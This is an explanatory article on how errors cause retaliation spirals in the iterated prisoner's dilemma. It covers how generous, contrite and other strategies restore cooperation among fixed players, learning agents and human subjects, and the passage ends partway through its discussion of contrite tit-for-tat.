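# Noise, forgiveness and training choices that stop retaliation spirals among learning agents

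## Repeated games, errors, and how one mistake becomes a feud

A retaliation spiral, or feud, is a run of defections, each in response to an earlier one, between players who would both do better cooperating. Game theorists study them mostly in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where the same two players choose again and again between helping each other and looking after themselves. Strategies that answer defection with defection do well in this game, because a partner who expects punishment has a reason not to cheat. But if one player defects by accident, the partner punishes the accident, the first player punishes the punishment, and the two can go on like this for a long time. Theorists noticed this problem in the 1980s, and it matters again for software agents that learn by trial and error, because they make some random moves on purpose.

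### The games and the basic strategies

In a single prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Mutual cooperation gives each player R, the reward, and mutual defection gives each P, the punishment. If only one player defects, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. The most common values in the literature are T=5, R=3, P=1 and S=0, according to *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*. With these values, defecting scores higher whatever the partner does, getting 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. But if both players defect for this reason, each gets 1 point when they could have had 3.

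Repeating the game changes the reasoning only if the players don't know which round will be the last. *Game Dynamical Aspects of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1988) gives the standard argument. If both players know the number of rounds, defection is best in the last one, so neither has anything to lose by defecting in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Theorists therefore assume that another round always follows with some probability w, or they let the game run forever and compare average payoffs per round. They usually add the condition 2R > T + S, which makes steady cooperation (3 points a round) worth more than taking turns exploiting each other (2.5).

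Much of the mathematical work uses a simpler version, the donation game. A player who cooperates gives up c points and the partner gains b, with b greater than c. Defecting changes neither player's score. Each player therefore gets b − c if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets b and the cooperator loses c. A player always gains exactly c by defecting instead of cooperating, whatever the partner does. In the 5/3/1/0 game, the gain depends on the partner (2 points against a cooperator and 1 against a defector), so formulas for the donation game don't carry over to it unchanged.

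A strategy is a rule that picks a move given the history so far. Always-cooperate and always-defect ignore the history. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. Grim trigger is harsher, cooperating until the partner's first defection and then defecting forever. Anatol Rapoport submitted tit-for-tat to the two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, with 14 entries in one and 63 in the other. It won both, the second time against people who knew the earlier result and had tried to beat it. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007), in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, note that Axelrod's tournaments ran without errors, so they never exposed tit-for-tat's trouble with mistakes.

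Tit-for-tat is a reactive strategy, meaning that it responds only to the partner's last move. Two numbers describe such a strategy: p, the probability of cooperating after the partner cooperated, and q, the probability of cooperating after the partner defected. Tit-for-tat is (1, 0), always-cooperate is (1, 1) and always-defect is (0, 0). Grim trigger is not a reactive strategy, because a grim player must also remember its own past moves. The values of p and q can also account for mistakes. Nowak and Sigmund observe that a p of 0.95 can describe a player who randomises a little, or one who always means to return cooperation but slips 5% of the time. With an error rate of e per move, tit-for-tat becomes (1 − e, e).

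The degree of reciprocity, r = p − q, measures how strongly a player's move depends on the partner's previous move. Tit-for-tat with errors has r = 1 − 2e, close to the maximum of 1, while always-cooperate and always-defect both have r = 0.

### Two kinds of error

*Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, like most theoretical work on the subject, defines an execution error as a player intending one move and carrying out the opposite. In a perception error, the player carries out the intended move but the partner sees it wrongly. Ioannou (2014), in *Asymptotic behavior of strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, illustrates the difference with two Cold War incidents. In January 1968 an American B-52 carrying nuclear weapons crashed near Thule Air Base in Greenland and briefly raised tensions with the Soviet Union, which he counts as an error of execution. In September 1983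 Soviet forces shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 after it had strayed into prohibited airspace, which he counts as a misreading of the other side's move. Ioannou also allows for a player who misremembers its own last move, which matters only for strategies that depend on that move.

The two kinds of error have the same effect between two tit-for-tat players. Each player copies its partner's last move, with a chance e that the copy is reversed, either because the player misread that move or because it misplayed its own. For other strategies, the kind of error can matter a great deal. After an execution error, both players agree about what happened, and the one who slipped can know that it is at fault. After a perception error, they hold different histories, and neither has done anything wrong according to its own. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997) showed in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners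 / The Logic of Contrition* that a version of tit-for-tat which accepts punishment for its own slips recovers quickly from execution errors but still falls into feuds after perception errors. Misperception does not affect always-cooperate and always-defect, because they ignore the partner's moves.

### One error, move by move

The ten rounds below come from *Include noise*, a page in the manual of the Axelrod simulation library. Both players use tit-for-tat, and an asterisk marks a move that came out as the opposite of what the player intended. The payoffs are those of the 5/3/1/0 game.

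| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player A | C | C | C | D* | C | D | C | D | D | D |
| Player B | C | C | C | C | D | C | D | D* | D | D |
| A's payoff | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B's payoff | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In round 4, player A defects by accident. In round 5, B copies that defection while A copies B's cooperation from round 4, so only B defects. In round 6 they swap again. If nothing interrupted them, they would alternate forever, each scoring 5 and 0 in turn, an average of 2.5 per round. Nowak and Sigmund credit Reinhard Selten and Peter Hammerstein with describing this pattern in 1984.

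In round 8, B makes a second slip by defecting when it is its turn to cooperate, so both players defect in the same round. From then on, each copies the other's defection and earns 1 point a round. By round 10, the two slips have left each player 8 points short of a possible 30.

A different slip in round 8 would have ended the feud. It was A's turn to defect, and if A had cooperated by accident, both players would have cooperated in that round and from then on. Only an error can end a feud between tit-for-tat players, and errors end these feuds as readily as they start them.

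Either player could end the alternation alone and would gain by doing so. Suppose A cooperated in round 5 and B defected. If A retaliates, as it would under tit-for-tat, it earns 5 now and 0 in the next round. If A cooperates instead, B also cooperates, because it copies A's move from round 5, and A earns 3 now and in every round until the next error. With these payoffs, cooperating earns more overall whenever the chance of another round is above two in three. Boerlijst and colleagues use this choice to show that once errors occur, tit-for-tat is not the best reply to itself. It is therefore not evolutionarily stable, meaning that a population of tit-for-tat players can't keep out every rival strategy. But A doesn't know that B plays tit-for-tat. If B always defects, cooperating earns A 0 instead of 1, and A's readiness to retaliate protects it.

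The form a feud takes also depends on the timing of moves. Neill (2001), in *Optimality Under Noise*, compares the usual simultaneous game with one in which players take turns, as vampire bats do when a bat that has fed shares food with a hungry one. In the turn-taking game, a single mistaken defection between two tit-for-tat players makes both defect on every turn until another error occurs, instead of alternating defections, because each player copies the other's last move.

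### Why any error rate leads to the same average

The long-run cost follows from a Markov chain, a process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present one. The chain has four states, one for each possible outcome of a round: CC, CD, DC and DD, with A's move written first. After CC both players intend to cooperate. Both succeed with probability (1 − e)², one particular player slips alone with probability e(1 − e), and both slip with probability e². After CD player A intends to defect and B to cooperate, so the likeliest next state is DC. The full table for two tit-for-tat players is:

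| From / to | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | (1 − e)² | e(1 − e) | e(1 − e) | e² |
| CD | e(1 − e) | e² | (1 − e)² | e(1 − e) |
| DC | e(1 − e) | (1 − e)² | e² | e(1 − e) |
| DD | e² | e(1 − e) | e(1 − e) | (1 − e)² |

Each row must add up to 1, and here each column does too. As a result, if the pair has a one-quarter chance of being in each state, it will have the same chances one round later. For example, its chance of being in CC next round is a quarter of the CC column's sum, which is again a quarter. Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016) explain in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* why no other long-run distribution is possible. With errors, every entry in the table is positive, so the pair can get from any state to any other, and the chain settles into a single distribution wherever it began.

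The average payoff is then (R + S + T + P)/4, or (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25, compared with 3 for two error-free players. Two players who always try to cooperate but slip in 5% of their moves average 2.95, so the slips themselves account for about 0.05 of the 0.75-point loss and retaliation accounts for the other 0.70.

The long-run average does not depend on the error rate e, so a pair that slips once in a thousand moves has the same average as a pair that slips once in ten. The error rate does affect how quickly the pair approaches that average. Starting from mutual cooperation, a pair with e = 0.05 goes about ten rounds before anyone slips, and a pair with e = 0.01 goes about fifty. Feuds also last longer when errors are rarer. The probability that a given player cooperates in round n is ½ + ½(1 − 2e)ⁿ, which falls towards one half more slowly when e is small. At an error rate of 1%, it is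 91% in round 10 and 51% in round 200. A short experiment with rare errors can therefore make tit-for-tat look sound before feuds have had time to build up.

Two grim-trigger players do worse. Either player's first slip sets off permanent mutual defection, after which they cooperate only by accident. At e = 0.05, both players then defect in 90.25% of rounds, each is the lone defector in 4.75%, and both cooperate in 0.25%. The average payoff is 0.9025 × 1 + 0.0475 × 5 + 0.0475 × 0 + 0.0025 × 3, or about 1.15. Ioannou's calculation for two unconditional defectors who slip 10% of the time has the same form and gives 1.29. Many theorists use a version of grim that depends only on the previous round. Two such players resume cooperating whenever both cooperate by mistake in the same round, which raises the average at 5% errors to about 1.19. That small gain disappears as errors become rarer, so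 Baek and colleagues class grim as a "self-defector", a strategy whose cooperation with its own copy falls to zero as the error rate does.

### The payoff formula for reactive strategies

For the donation game there is a shortcut that replaces the four-state table. Let x₁ and x₂ be the long-run probabilities that players 1 and 2 cooperate in a round. Player 1 cooperates with probability q₁ after a defection, and with a probability higher by r₁ after a cooperation, so

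x₁ = q₁ + r₁x₂ and x₂ = q₂ + r₂x₁.

Player 1 receives b whenever the partner cooperates and pays c whenever it cooperates itself, which makes its average payoff bx₂ − cx₁. Solving the two equations gives the formula that Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, use:

π₁ = [b(q₁r₂ + q₂) − c(q₂r₁ + q₁)] / (1 − r₁r₂).

Two tit-for-tat players with errors make an easy test, with q = e and r = 1 − 2e for both. When the players are identical, x = q/(1 − r), so here x = e/2e = 1/2. Each player receives b half the time and loses c half the time, for an average of (b − c)/2, which is half of what full cooperation would bring. The Markov chain gives the same average, [(b − c) − c + b + 0]/4 = (b − c)/2. The formula breaks down at e = 0, because r₁r₂ is 1 and the denominator is zero. This is expected, since without errors the players continue whatever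 pattern they began with, and the long-run payoff depends on their opening moves.

For identical players the cooperation rate can also be written q/(q + 1 − p), where 1 − p is the chance that a player defects after the other cooperates, and q is the chance that it cooperates after the other defects. Tit-for-tat does badly under noise because these two chances are equal, which makes the cooperation rate one half. Generous tit-for-tat deliberately raises q by forgiving a fixed share of defections, and this increases the cooperation rate.

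### Feuds and unconditional defection

Feuding players, unlike unconditional defectors, would cooperate again if their partner did (or would have, before a grudge became permanent). Some forgiveness therefore ends a feud between tit-for-tat players with little loss of points, but a player who forgives an unconditional defector keeps losing points without changing the defector's behavior.

The cooperation rate, which many experiments report, doesn't separate the two. The values below are for the 5/3/1/0 game with a 5% error rate.

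| Pair | Cooperation rate | Payoff per round | Degree of reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two always-cooperators | 95% | 2.95 | 0 |
| Two tit-for-tat players | 50% | 2.25 | 0.9 |
| Two players who toss a coin | 50% | 2.25 | 0 |
| Always-cooperate with always-defect | 50% | 0.20 and 4.70 | 0 |
| Two grim players, after the first slip | 5% | 1.15 | 0 from then on |
| Two always-defectors | 5% | 1.15 | 0 |

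A cooperation rate of 50% can come from two reciprocators who move in and out of feuds, two players who act at random, or one player exploiting the other. Individual payoffs reveal the exploitation, but they don't distinguish reciprocators from random players. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* points out that tit-for-tat players who make errors earn as little as two players who choose at random. To tell these pairs apart, an experimenter has to estimate p and q, which are how often a player cooperates after its partner cooperates and after its partner defects.

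The bottom two rows are harder to tell apart. Once a mistake has set off defection between two grim players, their moves are statistically identical to those of two players who never meant to cooperate, so estimates of p and q from those later rounds can't distinguish them. Only the early rounds differ, because the grim players cooperated until one of them made a mistake. Making one player cooperate for a round and watching the response is a useful test for tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the next round, but not for grim, which keeps defecting. If researchers report only a low final cooperation rate for the agents they trained, a reader can't know whether training produced defectors or reciprocators that began retaliating after one bad round, and it would be premature to conclude that the agents need more forgiveness.

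### Agents that learn

All the players so far have had fixed strategies. A learning agent changes its strategy in response to the payoffs it receives, and most methods for doing this fall into two families. In value learning the agent keeps an estimate, for each situation and each move, of the total payoff to come. The standard version, Q-learning, updates the estimate after every round:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[payoff + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

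Here s is the situation (for instance, both players' last moves), a is the move, s′ is the situation that follows, and the maximum is over the moves a′ available there. The discount factor γ sets how much future payoffs count, and the learning rate α sets how much a single experience shifts the estimate. The agent mostly takes the move with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε, the exploration rate, it takes a random one to learn what the alternatives are worth. Policy-gradient methods don't use a table of estimates. Instead, the agent's strategy is a set of numbers, p and q in the simplest case, and training adjusts them in the direction that raises the average payoff. Either kind of agent can train against fixed partners or in self-play, where the partners are copies of the agent or other agents learning at the same time.

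Errors affect what such agents learn as well as how they play. In a small simulation in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2021), a Q-learner faced a grim partner. When the partner made no errors, the learner ended up playing grim itself, whether it gave future rewards a lot of weight (γ = 0.9) or little (γ = 0.2). When the partner slipped in one move out of a hundred, the patient learner still arrived at grim, but the impatient one switched to unconditional defection. An error-free grim partner never returns to cooperation once provoked, so the learner seldom gets to correct its estimates of what each move is worth during cooperation. The partner's slips restore cooperation and give the learner more chances to correct those estimates. For the impatient learner, the corrected estimates were 6.25 points for defecting and 5.25 for cooperating,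 so it defected.

Self-play adds a further difficulty because the usual guarantees for Q-learning assume a fixed environment, and a partner who is also learning keeps changing it. In Wolfe and Plotkin's formula, player 1 loses c for each extra unit of cooperation and gains br₂ from its partner's response, where r₂ is the strength of that response. A gradient learner therefore drifts towards cooperation when its partner's degree of reciprocity is above c/b and towards defection when it is below. If b is twice c, the threshold is 0.5, and a learner facing a partner with r = 0.9 becomes more cooperative. But the partner is also adjusting its own p and q, and if its reciprocity falls below 0.5, the learner starts learning to defect. In Wolfe and Plotkin's simulations, whole populations ended at always-defect or near generous tit-for-tat depending on how much their members' learning rates differed.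 Fixed tit-for-tat players in a feud remain reciprocators, so a lucky error can restore cooperation. Learners may lose their reciprocity during the feud and become unconditional defectors, who will not return to cooperation when a partner cooperates by accident.

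## How much to forgive: generous tit-for-tat and its limits

An agent using generous tit-for-tat always intends to cooperate after its partner cooperates. After the partner defects, it intends to cooperate with a fixed probability g, called its generosity. If it mistakenly makes the opposite move a share e of the time, it actually cooperates after a defection with probability q = e + g(1 − 2e), which includes both intended forgiveness and accidental failures to retaliate. Ordinary tit-for-tat has g = 0, and always-cooperate has g = 1.

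A slip between two generous players starts the same alternating defections as between two tit-for-tat players, but whoever is due to retaliate cooperates instead with probability g. If no other slip intervenes, the feud lasts (1 − g)/g retaliations on average, which is nine for g = 0.1 and two for g = 1/3. Feuds therefore end even without a lucky error. The cooperation rate is q/(q + e), which approaches 100% as errors become rare, whereas the rate for tit-for-tat stays at 50%. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, found that some unconditional generosity repairs the damage noise does to tit-for-tat without opening a player to exploitation. How much generosity is safe depends on the payoffs.

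### The limit in the donation game

Suppose a reactive player (p, q) faces a partner who cooperates in a share x of rounds. With r as its degree of reciprocity, the player then cooperates in a share q + rx, and the partner earns

b(q + rx) − cx = bq + (br − c)x.

The partner receives bq whether it cooperates or defects, and it gains by cooperating only if r is greater than c/b. The learners in Wolfe and Plotkin's model change direction at the same threshold.

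Forgiveness raises q, so it increases what the partner gets for nothing, and it lowers r by the same amount, so it reduces the return on cooperating. Since p = 1 − e for a generous player, r is 1 − e − q. Setting this equal to c/b gives the highest safe value,

q = 1 − e − c/b.

If g is the intended probability of forgiving a defection, then r = (1 − 2e)(1 − g), and the limit is g = 1 − (c/b)/(1 − 2e). When b is twice c, a player who makes no errors can forgive up to half of all defections. The limit falls to 44% at an error rate of 5%, 17% at 20%, and zero at 25%, where even strict tit-for-tat only just makes cooperation worthwhile. More noise therefore lowers the limit on forgiveness, even though it causes more accidental defections.

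When a player forgives exactly up to the limit, its partner earns bq whatever the partner does. If both players forgive this much, each earns b(1 − e) − c. With b = 2, c = 1 and 5% errors, that is 0.90 per round, compared with 0.95 for unconditional cooperators and 0.50 for a tit-for-tat pair. Wolfe and Plotkin describe b(1 − e) − c as the most a population can earn while still keeping out less cooperative strategies.

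### The limit for other payoffs

In the 5/3/1/0 game, the gain from defecting depends on what the partner does, and generosity has two limits. They are easiest to see when players make no errors. A generous player responds only to its partner's last move, so a partner who wants to earn more than steady cooperation's R a round has only two plans to consider. It can defect every round, or it can alternate between defecting and cooperating. More complicated plans mix these two with steady cooperation and can't earn more than the best of the three.

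If the player cooperates in a share q of rounds with a partner who always defects, the partner averages qT + (1 − q)P per round. This is no more than R as long as q ≤ (R − P)/(T − P).

A partner that alternates between defecting and cooperating gains T − R in each round when it defects. When it cooperates in the next round, the player retaliates with probability 1 − q, and the partner then loses R − S. Alternating is no better for the partner than always cooperating as long as q ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S).

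The safe level of generosity is the smaller of the two values. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the condition against constant defection allows 1/2 and the condition against alternation allows 1/3, so the limit is 1/3. In the donation game both expressions reduce to 1 − c/b, so one condition was enough there. *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case of the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, by Núñez Rodríguez and Neves (2016), gives payoff formulas for reactive players that confirm both values. Their payoff table lists a constant defector's average directly, and a partner who occasionally defects earns more than R against a generous player once q passes the alternation limit. They credit Molander with discovering generous tit-for-tat and Nowak and Sigmund with rediscovering it in 1990.

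### What forgiveness earns and what a defector takes

The payoffs below are averages per round in the 5/3/1/0 game with 5% errors. The last two columns describe a match against an always-defector, who also errs 5% of the time.

| Generosity g | Each of two such players | Always-defector's payoff | Player's payoff against the defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (tit-for-tat) | 2.25 | 1.33 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 2.67 | 1.66 | 1.01 |
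| 1/3 | 2.86 | 2.45 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 2.90 | 3.01 | 0.65 |
| 1 (always-cooperate) | 2.95 | 4.70 | 0.20 |

For g = 1/3, the realised q is 0.05 + 0.9/3 = 0.35 and each player cooperates in 0.35/0.40 = 87.5% of rounds. Forgiving one defection in ten recovers about 60% of the payoff that tit-for-tat loses to feuds, and forgiving one in three recovers 87%. Forgiving more often than that adds little, while an always-defector's payoff keeps rising. At g = 0.5 a defector earns 3.01, more than the 2.90 it would earn by playing generous tit-for-tat itself.

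A forgiveness rate of 1/3 is slightly too high when players make errors, because errors weaken the link between a partner's moves and the responses it gets. With 5% errors, a partner who alternates against a player with g = 1/3 averages 2.91, a little more than the 2.86 that two generous players earn. At this error rate, the limit on g is about 0.29. Two players who forgive at that rate average 2.84 with each other, only 0.02 less than at 1/3.

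Generosity does invite exploitation by partners that defect out of fixed habit or because they care about outscoring their opponent. Keeping g within the limit ensures that a partner can't raise its own payoff by defecting, but it doesn't stop the partner from defecting anyway or protect the generous player's score if it does. A partner that adjusts to its payoffs will move towards cooperation, but these partners won't. At g = 1/3, an always-defector earns 2.45, although it could have earned 2.86 by cooperating, and the generous player earns only 0.80. The generous player would do better to defect as well and earn 1.15. A rule with a constant g can't switch to defection, since it forgives the hundredth defection as readily as the first, but a player that weighs the evidence about whether a defection was an accident can.

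A generous player also scores lower than a stricter partner in their match. Núñez Rodríguez and Neves prove this for any amount of forgiveness above zero against a slightly noisy tit-for-tat player. In the example, the generous player gets 2.69 and its tit-for-tat partner gets 2.86. A second tit-for-tat player in the generous player's place would have got only 2.25, so forgiving is still worthwhile, even though the partner benefits more.

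### Tournaments and evolving populations

Whether generosity succeeds overall depends on who else is playing, so tournament results hold for their particular field of entrants. In *When in Doubt*, Bendor, Kramer and Stout (1991) ran a noisy version of Axelrod's computer tournament. The strategies that did well were generally generous, meaning they cooperated more than their partners did, and tit-for-tat did rather poorly. A later comparison by Wu and Axelrod also favoured generosity, along with a rule for accepting punishment after one's own mistakes. *Uncertainty and the Evolution of Cooperation*, which treats noisy tournaments more generally, shows that imperfect information about a partner's moves creates a sharp trade-off between being cooperative and being hard to exploit; generous tit-for-tat is one compromise between the two.

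In an evolutionary simulation, unlike in a tournament, successful strategies multiply, so a strategy also has to do well in the population that its own success creates. Nowak and Sigmund ran the best-known of these simulations in 1992, and Núñez Rodríguez and Neves describe its design. The population began with equal shares of 100 reactive strategies. Nowak and Sigmund drew 99 at random, each with its own p and q, and added one near-copy of tit-for-tat, (0.99, 0.01). From then on, a strategy's share grew if it earned more than the population average and shrank if it earned less.

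At first the strategy closest to always-defect seemed about to take over. Once most of the easily exploited strategies were nearly gone, the near-tit-for-tat players increased until they looked like the winners. After a much longer time they declined too, and the strategy closest to (1, 1/3), the limit derived above for the standard payoffs, drove out all the rest.

The example with 5% errors shows why the strict players had to come before the generous ones. Among always-defectors, tit-for-tat players lose very little, earning 1.10 to the defectors' 1.15, and they gain from every meeting with their own kind. They outperform the defectors once they make up about 5% of the population. Players with g = 1/3 lose seven times as much to each defector and have less of an advantage over defectors when they meet each other, so they need a share of about 46%, which they could hardly reach from a few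 individuals. Once tit-for-tat has removed the defectors, the generous players spread, because they earn 2.69 against it, while it earns 2.25 against itself. An article in *Discover* on the simulation makes the same point, that the nice players depend on less nice ones who later disappear. Sigmund told the magazine that he did not want to suggest that generous cooperation was the usual outcome.

Núñez Rodríguez and Neves checked the result mathematically in a smaller population with only three strategies: near-tit-for-tat, always-defect, and a generous strategy (1, q). They proved that the generous strategy can take over the whole population only if its forgiveness does not exceed a maximum level. This happens from a whole region of starting mixtures, though not from all of them. Above the maximum, cooperation may still survive, but in a weaker form.

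### When unconditional cooperators spread

A population of generous players can become more vulnerable to defectors even if it starts with none. In the donation game, a generous player whose r is above c/b makes full cooperation its partners' best reply. Unconditional cooperators therefore do at least as well among generous players as the generous players do themselves, so they can spread. Because they cooperate even with defectors, defectors can invade more easily as unconditional cooperators become more common.

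If unconditional cooperators make up a share u of the population and the rest have reciprocity r, a newcomer who treats everybody alike faces an average reciprocity of (1 − u)r. The newcomer does better by defecting when this is less than c/b. With b = 2, c = 1 and 5% errors, as before, players who forgive 44% of defections, the maximum, earn 0.90 a round, but the presence of any unconditional cooperators makes defecting worthwhile. Players who forgive 20% earn 0.82 and are safe until unconditional cooperators reach 31% of the population. Tit-for-tat players are safe until that share reaches 44%, but earn only 0.50. Forgiving less than the maximum can therefore give some protection while lowering the payoff by about a tenth in this case.

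Generous tit-for-tat doesn't guarantee that cooperation lasts. According to Wolfe and Plotkin, when Imhof and Nowak added mutation to the reactive-strategy model, the population no longer stayed at generous tit-for-tat but moved indefinitely between cooperative and uncooperative phases. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) adds that the outcome depends on how often new strategies appear. When mutations are rare, cooperation among reactive players evolves only if b is considerably more than twice c. Frequent mutations keep many strategies in the population at once, which makes cooperation easier to establish.

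Learners can also overshoot the limit. In one of Wolfe and Plotkin's simulations, with b = 2c, the agents' average forgiveness rose to about one half, which is the limit when errors are very rare. Several of the most forgiving agents then began to return cooperation less reliably, since their partners were now unlikely to punish them. Most of the population responded by forgiving less, and nearly all of the agents that had begun to cheat went back to reciprocating. This recovery depended on how the agents learned. In a population where all agents learned at the same rate, a slight excess of forgiveness ended cooperation for good.

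### Generosity in experiments with people

Unlike computer strategies, people can resent being let down and wonder whether a partner meant it, so Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar (2002), in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, tested generosity on people. They recruited 205 participants and analysed the results of 184, after excluding those who misunderstood the task or the noise and one who became suspicious. In each of 53 trials, a participant chose how many of ten coins to give to a partner. Each coin was worth half a guilder if kept and a whole guilder to the partner if given, so b was twice c. The sums were hypothetical, but participants believed that higher earnings would improve their chances in a raffle for book vouchers.

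The partner was a computer program. It gave six coins first, then either matched the participant's last gift (tit-for-tat) or gave one coin more. In the noisy conditions, on every sixth trial except the last few, noise removed two coins from the intended gift of the participant, the program or each in turn. Participants knew this could happen, but not when the partner's gift had been altered.

| Program | No noise | Noise on both sides in turn | Noise on participant's gifts | Noise on program's gifts |
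|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 7.63 | 5.15 | 5.47 | 4.60 |
| Tit-for-tat plus one coin | 6.77 | 6.81 | 6.57 | 6.30 |

The figures are the average number of coins participants meant to give. Noise reduced giving by roughly a third against strict tit-for-tat but made no significant difference against the generous version. Participants also rated the generous program kinder and less selfish than the strict one, and noise hurt the strict program's reputation more. Without noise, generosity didn't help. Participants gave slightly less to the generous program than to the strict one, though the difference was not statistically significant.

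The design favoured generosity in that every error took coins away. Two partners who matched each other could not recover from these losses, whereas the program that added a coin could make up a loss of two coins within a few trials. In the usual models, an error can also turn a defection into cooperation.

The program's kind of generosity is also safer than forgiving at random. A participant who gave one more coin got one more in the next trial, as with strict tit-for-tat, except that giving ten coins brought no more than giving nine. A participant who gave nothing could count on only one coin a trial. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can only cooperate or defect, so it can only be generous by weakening the link between its partner's move and its own. Where agents can cooperate by degrees, they may be able to safely forgive more than the formula with c/b allows.

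In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012), 384 people at Harvard played a series of repeated donation games with changing partners. Each round had a 7/8 chance of being followed by another, so matches lasted about eight rounds on average. In the main treatments, each move had a 1/8 chance of being flipped to its opposite. Subjects knew this error rate and were told when their own move had been flipped, but not when their partner's had. The benefit-to-cost ratio b/c was 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4 across treatments.

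The donation game's threshold has to be adjusted here because a partner's response comes a round later and has only a 7/8 chance of coming at all. Cooperating with a reactive player is therefore worthwhile if 7/8 × r is greater than c/b. With errors of 1/8, tit-for-tat has r = 0.75, which gives 0.656. At b/c = 1.5, c/b is 0.667, so even tit-for-tat, the strictest form of reciprocity, falls just short of making cooperation worthwhile. The experimenters also found that always defecting is the only equilibrium in that treatment. Subjects there cooperated in 32% of moves, compared with 49–61% in the treatments with higher ratios. Always-defect was the most common strategy at 1.5 and earned the most, while at the higher ratios cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones.

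Fudenberg and colleagues separate leniency, which is not retaliating for a first defection, from forgiveness, which is returning to cooperation after a punishment. Generous tit-for-tat uses a single number for both. Their subjects were very lenient. In the three treatments where cooperation could be an equilibrium, they cooperated in 63–77% of the rounds right after a partner's first defection, compared with 13–42% in similar games without errors. Once cooperation had broken down, they returned to it in 18–33% of rounds, only somewhat more often than the 6–28% in games without errors.

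Generous tit-for-tat could not safely be that lenient. With these errors and match lengths, a player with a constant g can safely forgive about 24% of defections at b/c = 2, 39% at 2.5 and 62% at 4. The subjects could be more lenient at first because many of them kept count of defections. An estimated 65% used strategies that looked back further than the last round, against 28% in the games without errors. Tit-for-two-tats was among the most common cooperative strategies. It defects only after two defections in a row, so it never punishes an isolated one. Others were versions of grim that waited for two or three bad rounds before defecting permanently. Few subjects used tit-for-tat itself.

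Counting also has a weakness, because a partner who notices that tit-for-two-tats never punishes an isolated defection can defect every other round. In the 5/3/1/0 game without errors, that partner would average 4 points a round and leave the lenient player with 1.5. Some subjects said they tried to exploit others' leniency, usually by defecting first and then cooperating. Random forgiveness at a safe rate avoids this, because every defection then carries the same risk of retaliation.

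Leniency did not make up for heavy noise. At b/c = 4, subjects cooperated in 78% of moves without errors, 82% with errors of 1/16 and 59% with errors of 1/8. In an experiment reported in *Noisy Payoffs in Prisoner's Dilemma*, Evans and Sesmero (2022) also found less cooperation when random variation in payoffs could mislead players about what their partner had done. Fudenberg and colleagues found that a substantial number of their subjects always defected in every treatment, even where this paid badly, and took this as a sign that subjects had not finished learning how others played. They also had subjects divide money with a stranger at the end of the session, to test whether the lenient ones were simply kinder, and concluded that leniency and forgiveness came mainly from strategic calculation.

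## Repairing an error without general leniency: contrition, win-stay lose-shift and limited punishment

Generous tit-for-tat ends feuds by letting some defections go unpunished, including deliberate ones. Several other rules end feuds without forgiving at random. Either the player who defected by mistake accepts retaliation without answering it, or both players defect for a set time and then return to cooperating.

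The table shows how play unfolds under five rules when A makes the same mistake in round 2, marked with an asterisk. Both players use the same rule, and A's move comes first in each pair. The last column compares each player's points with what they would have earned from unbroken cooperation in the 5/3/1/0 game.

| Rule | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Points lost by A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
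| Tit-for-tat | CC | D*C | CD | DC | CD | Grows until another error |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | CC | D*C | CD | CC | CC | 1 and 1 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | CC | D*C | DD | CC | CC | 0 and 5 |
| Prudent Pavlov | CC | D*C | DD | DD | CC | 2 and 7 |
| Tit-for-tat with anti-tit-for-tat | CC | D*C | DD | CD | CC | 3 and 3 |

### Contrite tit-for-tat

Robert Sugden proposed contrite tit-for-tat in 1986. It gives each player a good or bad standing, and both start with a good one. Cooperating always puts a player in good standing. Defecting puts a player in bad standing unless it was a justified punishment, meaning that the player was in good standing and the partner was not. A contrite player defects only when the punishment would be justified.

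A's slip in round 2 puts A in bad standing. In round 3, B punishes A without losing its good standing, and A regains good standing by cooperating. Both cooperate from round 4 on.

Players can't work out standings from a fixed number of past moves. When two players have been taking turns defecting, only the one who started is in bad standing, and Boerlijst and colleagues point out that the first defection may be too far back for any fixed memory to include. Players therefore have to update both standings every round. They also have to notice their own mistakes.

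Contrition repairs only the contrite player's own errors. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, give the example of a contrite player paired with ordinary tit-for-tat. If the tit-for-tat player defects by accident, the contrite player defects in response, the tit-for-tat player copies that defection, and the two take turns defecting until another error occurs.

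Two contrite players also fall into a feud when they disagree about what happened. Suppose both cooperate in round 2, but A misreads B's move as a defection. A judges B to be in bad standing and defects in round 3. B cooperated in round 2, so it counts A's defection as unprovoked and punishes it in round 4. But A saw B cooperate in round 3, which restored B's good standing in A's view, so A counts the punishment as a new offence. The players then take turns defecting, as two tit-for-tat players would.

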